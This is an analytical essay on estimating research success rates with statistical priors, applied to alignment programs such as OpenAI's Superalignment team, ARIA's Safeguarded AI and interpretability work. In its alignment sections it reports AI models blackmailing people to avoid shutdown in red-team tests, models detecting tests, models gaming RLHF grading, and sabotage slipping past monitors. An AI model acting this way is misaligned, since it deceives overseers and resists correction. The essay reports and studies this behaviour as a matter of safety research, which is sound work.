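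- *q* is the apparent rate, the share of programs that scorers call successes.
- *p* is the true rate, which the forecaster wants to know.
- *Se*, the sensitivity, is the chance that scorers call a real success a success.
- *Sp*, the specificity, is the chance that they call a real failure a failure.

The apparent successes include the real ones that scorers recognize and the failures that they wrongly pass:

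*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Solving this for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Researchers now also apply it to AI models that grade other models' work, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

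Scorers said that nine of the foundation's twenty programs met an original or revised goal, so *q* is 0.45. If their sensitivity is 0.95 and their specificity is 0.75, the true success rate is 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. In a group of 100 such programs, scorers would recognize 27 of the 29 real successes and mistake 18 of the 71 failures for successes, for a total of 45. A specificity of 0.75 is quite possible if scorers rely on final reports that redescribe the goals.

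Mistaking failures for successes inflates the reported success rate most when real successes are rare, because there are more failures to misjudge. Scorers who misjudge 10% of successes and 10% of failures will report a true rate of 10% as 18%. When the true rate is high, the reported rate can be too low instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Its reported rate is too high if the true rate is below 75% and too low if it is above. Ambitious programs nearly always have low true success rates, so their reported rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

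The correction works well when scorers are accurate and someone has measured their accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With those error rates, the formula leaves an apparent rate of 20% almost unchanged but lowers an apparent rate of 5% to about 2%. The study's main conclusions were the same with or without the correction.

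It works much less well for a reference class of research programs, because the result depends heavily on specificity. In the table, the apparent rate is fixed at 0.45 and the sensitivity at 0.95.

| Specificity | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 0.55 | 0 |

To measure specificity, the foundation would have to investigate some programs thoroughly and compare the findings with the original scores. Suppose the investigation finds twelve real failures, of which the scorers had passed three. That gives a specificity of 0.75, but the scorers could easily have passed one or five by chance, and the corrected rate would then be 0.42 or 0.06, respectively. With a specificity below 0.55, the formula gives a negative rate, a sign that at least one input is wrong.

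The correction makes the estimate less precise, even when the error rates are known exactly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a proof that the corrected estimate's variance grows in proportion to 1/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)². In the foundation's case, this raises the standard error from about 11 percentage points to about 16.

No correction is possible if the scores carry no information. Scorers who pass every program have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the formula divides by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar problem with an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions. The check reported no faults in one batch, which left nothing to scale up. The paper also warns that the error rates and the apparent rate must refer to the same unit. A forecaster can't use the rate at which scorers misjudge single milestones to correct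 scores for whole programs.

The World Bank's 34% can't go into the formula either, because it is a share of all projects, not of failures, and a project can drop a grade and still pass. For most reference classes, the correction is therefore more useful for testing how much scorers' errors could matter than for producing a final number. A forecaster who uses it should correct the raw rate before doing the beta-binomial update. A rate of 0.29 is equivalent to 5.7 successes in twenty programs, which gives a prior of 0.31.

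### Discounting loosely relevant history

Even accurate scores may come from programs that only loosely resemble the new one. The foundation's twenty programs might all have been in medicine, while the new one is in mathematics. Their scores would still be evidence about the new program, but they should count for less than scores from mathematics programs would.

A power prior counts each old program as a fraction of a program. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described the general method in 2000. The forecaster chooses a weight between 0 and 1 and raises the probability of the old record to that power. If the record has four successes and sixteen failures, its probability is proportional to *p*⁴(1 − *p*)¹⁶, where *p* is the chance that a program succeeds. Raising this to the power 0.25 gives *p*(1 − *p*)⁴, the same as for one success and four failures. With a uniform starting prior, the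 result is Beta(2, 5).

| Weight on the old record | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(5, 17) | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | Beta(3, 9) | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | Beta(2, 5) | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 |

At a weight of 0.25, the 95% range for *p* widens from 8–42% to 4–64%, as it should, because a forecaster with less relevant evidence should be less certain. The mean also rises, which is harder to defend. The new program's estimated chance of success goes up only because its history is less relevant, and with no relevant history the estimate would be 50%, even for a very ambitious goal.

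The problem comes from the uniform prior rather than the discounting. A forecaster who thinks that about one ambitious program in ten succeeds could start from Beta(1, 9) instead. With the old record, the mean is then 0.17 at full weight and 0.13 at a weight of 0.25, so discounting moves the estimate back towards one in ten. Heavier discounting makes the estimate depend more on the prior, so the forecaster has more need to justify the prior separately.

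Different programs can have different weights. Suppose four of the twenty were in mathematics, and one of those four succeeded. If those four get a weight of 1 and the other sixteen get 0.25, the twenty programs count as eight, with 1.75 successes and 6.25 failures. The uniform prior then becomes Beta(2.75, 7.25), which has a mean of 0.28.

Discounting can also account for programs whose outcomes had a common cause. If ten programs failed because none could get the same instrument to work, they provide little more evidence than one failure would, and counting all ten in full makes the prior much too confident.

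No formula determines how much weight the old record should get. If the new kind of program already has some results, a statistician can check how well the old record fits them, but a new approach usually has none. It is best to choose two or three weights before looking at the outcomes and show the prior at each.

### Averaging over success rules

Each success rule defines a different event, so a forecaster who can't decide between rules can't solve the problem by averaging their priors. The four priors in the first table include 14% for one kind of success and 73% for another. Their mean is 39%, but that isn't the probability of any event.

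Averaging makes sense when someone else will decide what counts as success. Suppose two researchers bet on whether the new program will succeed, and a judge will settle the bet. A forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the judge will use the original goal, a 30% chance that the judge will accept a revised goal, and a 10% chance that the judge will accept any delivery. Weighting the probability of success under each standard by these chances gives 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.73, or about a 0.35 chance that the judge will declare a success. This is a real probability because it refers to one event, the judge's verdict.

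A funder usually isn't trying to guess which rule someone will apply, and different results are useful to it for different purposes. Averaging the four priors would mislead both a funder who needs the original result and one who would be happy with a good revised goal. Reporting each prior with its rule lets the first use 0.23 and the second use 0.45.

The estimates range from 0.14 to 0.73 because each rule measures something different. They would still differ if the foundation had scored a thousand programs, and further research would not necessarily narrow the range. It is also wider than the range of 0.08 to 0.42 that comes from having only twenty programs, so reporting only the statistical uncertainty for one rule would leave out most of the disagreement between the estimates.

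### Davidson's priors for AI

Sometimes a forecaster has no finished programs to count, only a long effort that has not yet reached its goal. Tom Davidson faced this problem when he estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how AI systems worked and how good they were, and used only the effort made so far and the fact that nobody had succeeded.

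In "Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines", Tom Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial that succeeds if it produces artificial general intelligence. Researchers usually date the field from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 there had been 64 failures. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson rejected this answer because the rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research almost never succeeds so fast. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. With trials of one month instead of one year, the chance within ten years becomes 99%.

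His solution replaces the uniform prior with one that has two adjustable settings. The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how slowly the forecaster gives up hope as failures accumulate. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

*v*/(*v*/*f* + *n*)

This is the beta-binomial update again, starting from Beta(*v*, *v*/*f* − *v*). The forecaster acts as if *v* of *v*/*f* earlier trials had succeeded. Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is 1/2 and *v* is 1.

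Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the method by a research group that studies trends in AI, shows that failures lower the chance less when *v* is larger. If *f* is 1/100, then 100 failures lower the chance to 1/200 when *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 when *v* is 10. Davidson mostly set *v* to 1 and found that reasonable alternatives changed his results little.

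His results depend much more on *f*. The table shows them for *v* = 1, with each calendar year as a trial.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, after failure up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1% |

Davidson's central value was 1/300. Sixty-four years of failure lower this only to 1/364, so nearly all of the forecast comes from the initial judgment. Davidson himself concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036.

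He also tried counting trials by growth in researcher-years and in the computing power used to train AI systems. Both were growing fast, so these versions count more trials before 2036, and their central estimates were 8% and 15%. His overall estimate of 8% is a weighted average of the three versions, with some weight on a later starting date and a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. Other weights he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

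The objection to averaging over success rules doesn't apply to this average, because all the versions estimate the chance of the same event. They model it differently, and Davidson's method shifts weight away from versions that assigned a higher probability to success before 2020. But he chose the initial weights by intuition, and the range is more informative than the 8%. Neither is a current forecast, since the method excludes all evidence of how capable AI systems have become.

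### The missing data

To choose *f*, Davidson looked at several reference classes, including technologies with a large effect on work and famous mathematical conjectures. The class closest to an ambitious research program was "ambitious but feasible technology" that a serious scientific field is trying to build. In a supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he wrote that he would ideally have gathered data on how often fields with ambitious goals succeed. Instead he listed about ten great advances, such as the one from powered flight to the Moon landing. These advances took 78 years on average.

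The list contained only successes, and Davidson acknowledged that he had left out many failures. He cut his conservative estimate of *f* by a factor of three to allow for this, but had no data on how large the cut should be. He thought the bias was a little smaller than it seems, because a serious field would not work for decades on a hopeless goal. This is weak reassurance, because organisations seldom cancel even failing IT projects.

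Epoch AI made the same criticism more generally: the method depends very heavily on a subjective choice of reference classes, and a different choice can greatly change the conclusion. (Its summary gives the first-trial probability as 4%, but in Davidson's report 4% is the probability of AGI by 2036 that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/300.) It also questioned the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. Under that assumption, if the count began in ancient times, when people first tried to automate their work, AGI would have been as likely in any year then as it is now. Davidson addressed this by giving early years less weight, according to the size of the population or economy.

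Davidson also acknowledged that the method overestimates the chance of success in the next few years when the technology is obviously far from ready, and that it is insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI because the judgments behind *f* are too rough to reflect them. He tested the constant-chance assumption against models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower chances in the early decades, but their later estimates were within a factor of two of his own. This is reasonable support for using the assumption in a field more than sixty years old, but little support for using it with a new program that has to pass several stages in ten years.

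Scored programs could supply some of the data that Davidson lacked. With *v* = 1, the chance of success within the first *T* years is *T*/(1/*f* − 1 + *T*). The foundation's prior of 0.23 for meeting an original goal within ten years corresponds to an *f* of 1/35. If a new program has not succeeded after five years, its chance of succeeding by the end of the tenth falls to 5/44, or 11%. The other success rules give values of *f* from about 1/64, when counting only results that would not have happened without the program, to about 1/5, when counting any delivery.

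## How would alignment research be scored?

Before applying these methods to alignment research, a forecaster needs to decide what would count as success. People use "solving alignment" for goals that range from controlling AI systems far more intelligent than humans to making today's models lie less often. Few alignment programs are old enough to have a track record, and some of those have already closed or changed their goals.

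### What "solving alignment" means

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution by two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means having access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases, where "superintelligent" means vastly better than human experts at almost every cognitive task. Carlsmith then distinguishes four outcomes.

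| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Failing | Humans lose control to AI systems |
| Avoiding the problem | Humans keep control, and nobody builds superintelligent agents |
| Handling the problem | Humans build such agents and keep control, but can't safely use their main abilities |
| Solving the problem | Humans build such agents, keep control, can safely use their main abilities and have access to the main benefits |

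At present the world is avoiding the alignment problem. A treaty against building superintelligent agents might prevent disaster for decades, even if every alignment program failed to find a solution. A forecaster who counted the absence of disaster as a success for alignment research would then be crediting researchers with what the treaty achieved.

Carlsmith deliberately leaves out several stricter standards. His definition doesn't require methods that would work on the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, or that are efficient enough for careful developers to keep up with reckless ones. It doesn't even require safety for the next few decades. One developer could meet his definition after another developer's AI had already gone rogue. He accepts this because help from safe superintelligent AI would be so useful for meeting the stricter standards.

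Engineers often aim for much less than aligning superintelligence directly. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that his field only needs to build a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that people trust more than themselves to do it. He expects that model to then work out how to align superintelligence. In a later essay, Carlsmith supports this route, reasoning that such a model can be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger also favors the plan but warns that people may have to solve some of the hard problems themselves before they can trust an automated researcher.

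Some aims are narrower still, such as reducing one kind of bad behavior in current models. At Anthropic, one AI model sets up a scenario and tries to make another misbehave, and a third model judges the result. Leike reports that agentic misalignment, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, fell to almost zero with a model released in September 2025 and stayed there. He calls this kind of testing very imperfect, partly because models can sometimes tell they are being tested.

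The definition determines which past programs are comparable. Hubinger uses a scale from his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, landing on the Moon, or settling P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. Hubinger puts alignment near the steam engine if it only requires removing faults that people can easily detect. It could then be compared with industrial safety and software repair, where engineers see each failure and try again. If the goal is to build an automated researcher, better comparisons are programs that tried to build a new kind of machine, such as Apollo or Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

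Carlsmith's full definition sets a goal with no close precedent. The methods must work on systems whose actions people may not understand, and a bad enough failure would leave nobody able to try again. A forecaster who uses this definition should give the historical record less weight, and a base rate from software repair would be far too optimistic.

### The value of a near miss

Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he argues that the field has mostly faced the easy part of the problem so far, because people can still read what the models do and recognize misbehavior.

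Early in 2024 he had listed three ways in which training might produce dangerously misaligned models, and given each a chance of being catastrophic:

- Learning to predict text might be enough to create a misaligned model (5–10%).
- Later training by trial and error might bring out a harmful persona (10–15%).
- Training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, might reward models for gathering resources and power (20–25%).

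By November 2025 he had lowered the figure for text prediction to 1–5%, because larger models had not shown the problem. Harmful personas had appeared, but only in easily detected forms. Developers had done little training on long real-world tasks, so the danger he rated highest remained almost untested. Counting these as three equal milestones would give the field too much credit for its progress.

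If the hard part decides everything, alignment has something like a threshold value curve, and the speed of AI development sets the deadline. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. On that estimate, a method that needs three more years would come too late about half the time.

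In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano also put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. These are one expert's judgments, and they depend on how fast companies move. If governments slowed development, as Christiano hopes, the deadline would come later and every unfinished program would gain value.

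Other researchers disagree that near misses are worth little. They argue that nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI will be by default, so familiar measures, such as testing models harder for faults or training some models to watch others, might be enough with some luck. Many successful projects have looked chaotic to the people running them, and a safeguard with gaps can still stop a disaster.

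Both sides can agree that people will either lose control or keep it, but they disagree about how much a partial advance changes the chance of each. Suppose an advance doubles the odds of keeping control. If the chance was 50%, it rises to 67%, a gain of 17 percentage points. If it was 1%, it rises to about 2%. A partial advance is therefore worth a lot to someone who thinks the outcome is in real doubt, and very little to someone who thinks failure is almost certain.

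Imperfect safeguards also help more when they fail for different reasons. If three monitors each miss 20% of a model's sabotage attempts, and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of attempts will get past all three. If the misses all come from one trick that fools every monitor, 20% will.

The case for partial credit is stronger for funding decisions, because nobody has good grounds for putting the chance of success as low as 1%. But an estimate of whether anyone will solve alignment should give no credit for near misses, since lowering the risk of disaster is not the same as solving alignment. Partial credit will also be hard to check afterwards, because if no disaster happens, people may never learn whether one was coming or which safeguards prevented it.

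### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), describes a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a vast amount of computing power. The team would need a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge. It would search the resulting model for bad behavior and problems in its internal workings, and test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and trying to detect them. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

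The team lasted ten months. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned. Six people familiar with the work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20%, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for extra computing power. One of the six said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, so OpenAI could have waited until the fourth year to provide most of it. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike also said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

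The team failed to reach its original goal. It did publish research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, so its final score is "some" on a scale of none, some, most and all. Whether anyone will solve the core challenges in time is still a censored outcome, because the four years don't end until July 2027.

This failure is weak evidence against the plan because the team never had the resources the plan assumed. As with a program that loses its funding for outside reasons, a forecaster could treat the team as censored when estimating how often well-supported programs succeed. The same forecaster should count the team as a failure when estimating how often companies' programs succeed in practice.

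OpenAI set a useful standard for success when it said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had done so. The team could not simply declare that it had succeeded. But OpenAI did not say how much of the community had to agree, and experts can be persuaded by a bad argument. Agreement may also be hard to get. Hubinger and Leike work at the same company and both think current models are fairly well aligned, yet Hubinger remains very worried while Leike is more optimistic than he has ever been.

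Leike is still trying to build an automated alignment researcher at Anthropic. If he succeeds, any late credit for Superalignment should cover only what the team's own research added, because Carlsmith traces the idea to something Leike wrote in 2022, before the team existed.

### How Safeguarded AI changed its goals

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, with £59 million to spend over four years. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the program's original aim of building a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits on a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

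To use this approach on a grid, people would describe the grid in a mathematical model and specify which outcomes are unacceptable. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid and a proof that this keeps the risk of those outcomes below a set limit. A small, trusted program would check the proof. The operators would still have to trust the model of the grid and the list of unacceptable outcomes, but not the AI.

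ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the machine learning for this. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why it had cancelled the award. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought general-purpose models would soon be able to do much of the work. ARIA moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It then cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. The table follows her account of the old and new goals in *Safeguarded AI*.

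| | Original goals (2024) | Revised goals (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical aim | Show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees | Greatly increase the speed, scale and scope of mathematical modelling and proof |
| Wider purpose | Build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Make society more resilient |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a dedicated organisation | No separate funding |
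| First applications | Physical systems such as energy grids | Cybersecurity |

The technical aim widened to include tools for software, computer hardware and scientific models. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program's wider purpose became resilience instead. This is a large loss for a forecaster interested in alignment, because gatekeepers were meant to restrain powerful AI itself. A verified firewall may stop an AI system from breaking into a power station, but it doesn't change the system's goals.

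The change looks more like learning than rescue. ARIA announced the change before it had results on the new goals, and outsiders could compare its reasons with published measurements of AI progress. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also names an assumption that turned out to be wrong, that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple says he would probably have rejected every applicant for the £18 million anyway, so ARIA did not abandon a project that was close to delivering.

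The new goals need a clearer test. Ammann defines success during the program's lifetime as "credible proof points", meaning useful tools and demonstrations on important systems. As AI improves, she plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious. That is sensible, but it could let the program choose its own standard after seeing its results.

One secure piece of software would not be enough to show success, because a DARPA program called HACMS showed about a decade ago that mathematically verified software could withstand determined attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. ARIA hopes to use AI to make such work faster and cheaper, so a fair test would specify in advance how large the verified system must be and how much human effort it may take. ARIA plans to have a separate team attack each system it funds, which should make the security results harder to exaggerate.

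The split rating can't give a final score yet, because the program runs until the end of 2027. ARIA gives the program's total budget but not its spending by year, so even provisional weights are uncertain. Suppose evaluators in 2028 rate everything the program achieved as a 2 against its original goals and a 5 against its revised ones. The program will have lasted 42 months, counting from July 2024.

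| Basis for the weights | Share under original goals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Time, with the change in November 2025 | 40% | 3.8 |
| Time, with the change in May 2026 | 55% | 3.4 |
| Money, if ARIA had spent everything but the £18 million before the change | 69% | 2.9 |

The program passes in the first row and fails in the other two. The real share must be below 69%, because ARIA still had money for applications to allocate in May 2026. The World Bank's method uses the date of formal approval. That would favor May 2026, when ARIA published its new plan, although it had redirected the £18 million about six months earlier. For now, a forecaster should record the attempt to build agreement on gatekeepers as abandoned and treat the technical goals as censored.

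### Capabilities that arrive "by default"

Ammann writes that ARIA's programs should aim for results that would be unlikely without ARIA. Dalrymple cancelled the machine learning award because he expected many of the capabilities it was meant to produce to arrive soon "by default".

Suppose the program needs both good proof tools and an AI system that can use them. Suppose also that ARIA's tools have a 50% chance of working and nobody else will build any. If AI progress is slow, a suitable AI system has a 20% chance of arriving in time without the £18 million and a 50% chance with it. If progress is fast, the chance is 80% without the money and 90% with it.

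| | Slow AI progress | Fast AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the goal without the £18 million | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of reaching the goal with it | 25% | 45% |
| Difference made by the £18 million | 15 points | 5 points |

Fast progress makes the goal much more likely, but it cuts the difference the machine learning money makes by two-thirds. A forecaster who saw only that the goal had become more likely might wrongly conclude that the award had become a better investment.

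Faster AI progress also makes the tools more valuable. With no machine learning money, they raise the chance of success from zero to 10% if progress is slow and to 40% if it is fast. This supports ARIA's decision to move the money, as long as nobody else would build the tools. But better AI also makes it easier for other groups to build them, and Dalrymple says that AI companies are eager for new, difficult tasks to train their models on. If others had an independent 60% chance of producing equally good tools in time, ARIA's tools would add only 16 percentage points instead of 40.

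ARIA should therefore apply its test again to the tools. The most useful evidence would come from groups that started similar work before ARIA announced its program and without ARIA's money.

### Would RLHF have come anyway?

Alignment research that also improves a product is especially likely to happen anyway, because companies have a reason to pay for it. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model to give answers that would earn higher ratings. RLHF began partly as alignment research and became a standard way to train commercial chatbots.

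In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 against people who thought it had done more harm than good. One complaint was that RLHF had made chatbots commercially successful and so sped up a dangerous race. A critic in the essay's discussion argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that had caused much less excitement. The critic also thought RLHF's arrival was far from inevitable, because no other lab focused on AI capabilities, except Anthropic, had set up its own RLHF system in the year and a half between the two releases. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which slightly helps the critic's case.

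Christiano replied that training ChatGPT on examples of good conversations, without any ratings, would have had a very similar effect. He also thought the team behind ChatGPT would have developed RLHF anyway or found something equally good. If people had not adopted RLHF, he thought the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well.

He found one argument against the value of his early work more convincing. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF did not work well until models became larger than GPT-3. Researchers could have waited for other people to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods better suited to small models.

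Christiano's argument that a popular chatbot would have appeared without RLHF is stronger than the critic's case against it, because a company needed only a method that worked well enough. The critic's evidence about other laboratories is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so its system does not show that an independent group would have invented the method. The absence of other systems does not show that nobody could have built one, since rivals had little reason to hurry until ChatGPT's success showed how large the market was.

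Christiano's work could still have had an impact. If it brought RLHF forward by a year, it deserves credit for an extra year of better-behaved models and blame for whatever that year added to the AI race. It would be inconsistent to discount the harm because RLHF would have come anyway, but still claim the full benefit. Nobody has measured how much sooner RLHF arrived because of this work, and Christiano is judging his own work.

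RLHF is one of the clearest successes in alignment research if success is measured by use, but it does not meet any of the broader definitions of solved alignment. Field reports that Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF at the Toronto event as a temporary fix, because it rewards models for getting high scores and models are learning to game the grading.

### Interpretability at Google DeepMind

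Companies have less commercial reason to pay for a full understanding of how their models work. A modern AI model contains billions of numbers set by training, and mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what the model computes with them. Some hoped to reverse-engineer whole models and check directly whether they were safe.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from this aim over the previous year. The team would now work on specific problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, tests on current models that stand in for the real problem. The interviewer Rob Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead" because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

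Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) uses an example from Anthropic, whose researchers wanted to know how a Claude model would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested. Activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, gave them better results than more complex methods. The researchers could make use of the model's internal workings without a full account of the model.

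The team's leader says it failed to reach its original goal. This is only one team's result, and other researchers are continuing the ambitious work. Hubinger still sees interpretability as central, because a more capable model may get better at acting well in tests without getting better at hiding its thoughts. Forecasters can record a failure if they are scoring individual programs, but they should wait if they are scoring the goal itself.

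The new goal passes one important check because the team can fail to meet it. A claim to have partly understood a model is hard to refute, whereas a proxy task shows whether a method beats the alternatives. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this is the wrong comparison, because interpretability is resource-intensive and the proxy tasks compare it with less demanding methods that ignore a model's internal workings. On this view, the research that survives will be whatever performs best on the tasks, even if it adds nothing to anyone's understanding.

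This criticism is fair if the goal is understanding, but much weaker if the goal is safer AI, since a low-effort method that works is better than a high-effort one that doesn't. In either case, outsiders need to scrutinize the proxy tasks, because a team that chooses its own can make its new goal easy without anyone noticing, and success on a proxy matters only if it predicts success on the real problem. A split rating would be mostly guesswork here, because the change was gradual and was announced afterwards.

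### AI systems that do alignment research

AI models already do part of the work that Superalignment wanted to automate. Leike reports that Anthropic's Claude now writes almost all of the research code, which people mostly wrote by hand at the start of 2025, and does most of the transcript reading. Suppose a group of AI agents went further and found ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

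This would be a success at the narrow aim of reducing known failures in small models, but partial delivery of an automated researcher that could align superintelligence. "Some" would be a safer grade than "most", because the agents had measurements showing whether they were improving on each of the ten failures. Reducing all ten would not show that the same methods work on much larger models, or on a model that hides its faults from the people measuring them.

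Leike expects measurable problems to be the easiest part of alignment research to automate. He names several areas where researchers can already measure their progress numerically, but says Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear score for whether an answer is good. Choosing which problem to study is one such task. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes empirical work, which people can check with experiments, from conceptual work, which they mostly have to judge by thinking about it.

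The agents would deserve more credit if progress on measurable problems also helps with problems that are harder to measure. Carlsmith thinks it can help a great deal, because automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to check AI systems' work. Leike says judgments of taste take up only a small part of his team's research time, so automating everything else would make people much more productive. If they are right, the value of automated research rises well before anyone automates the hardest work.

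A reader of Leike's post pointed out that thousands of copies of one model may share the same blind spot, whereas human scientists make different mistakes and correct each other. More experiments might not fix this. Ordinary research also involves fuzzy judgments throughout, such as which results look interesting enough to report, so people can't simply check those judgments by hand and leave the rest to the agents.

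Hubinger's work suggests a harder test. He recommends studying models that researchers have deliberately misaligned, because the researchers then know what is wrong and can tell whether a method finds it. Automated researchers would deserve a higher grade if they could find and repair such a fault without knowing beforehand what it was or how to measure it.
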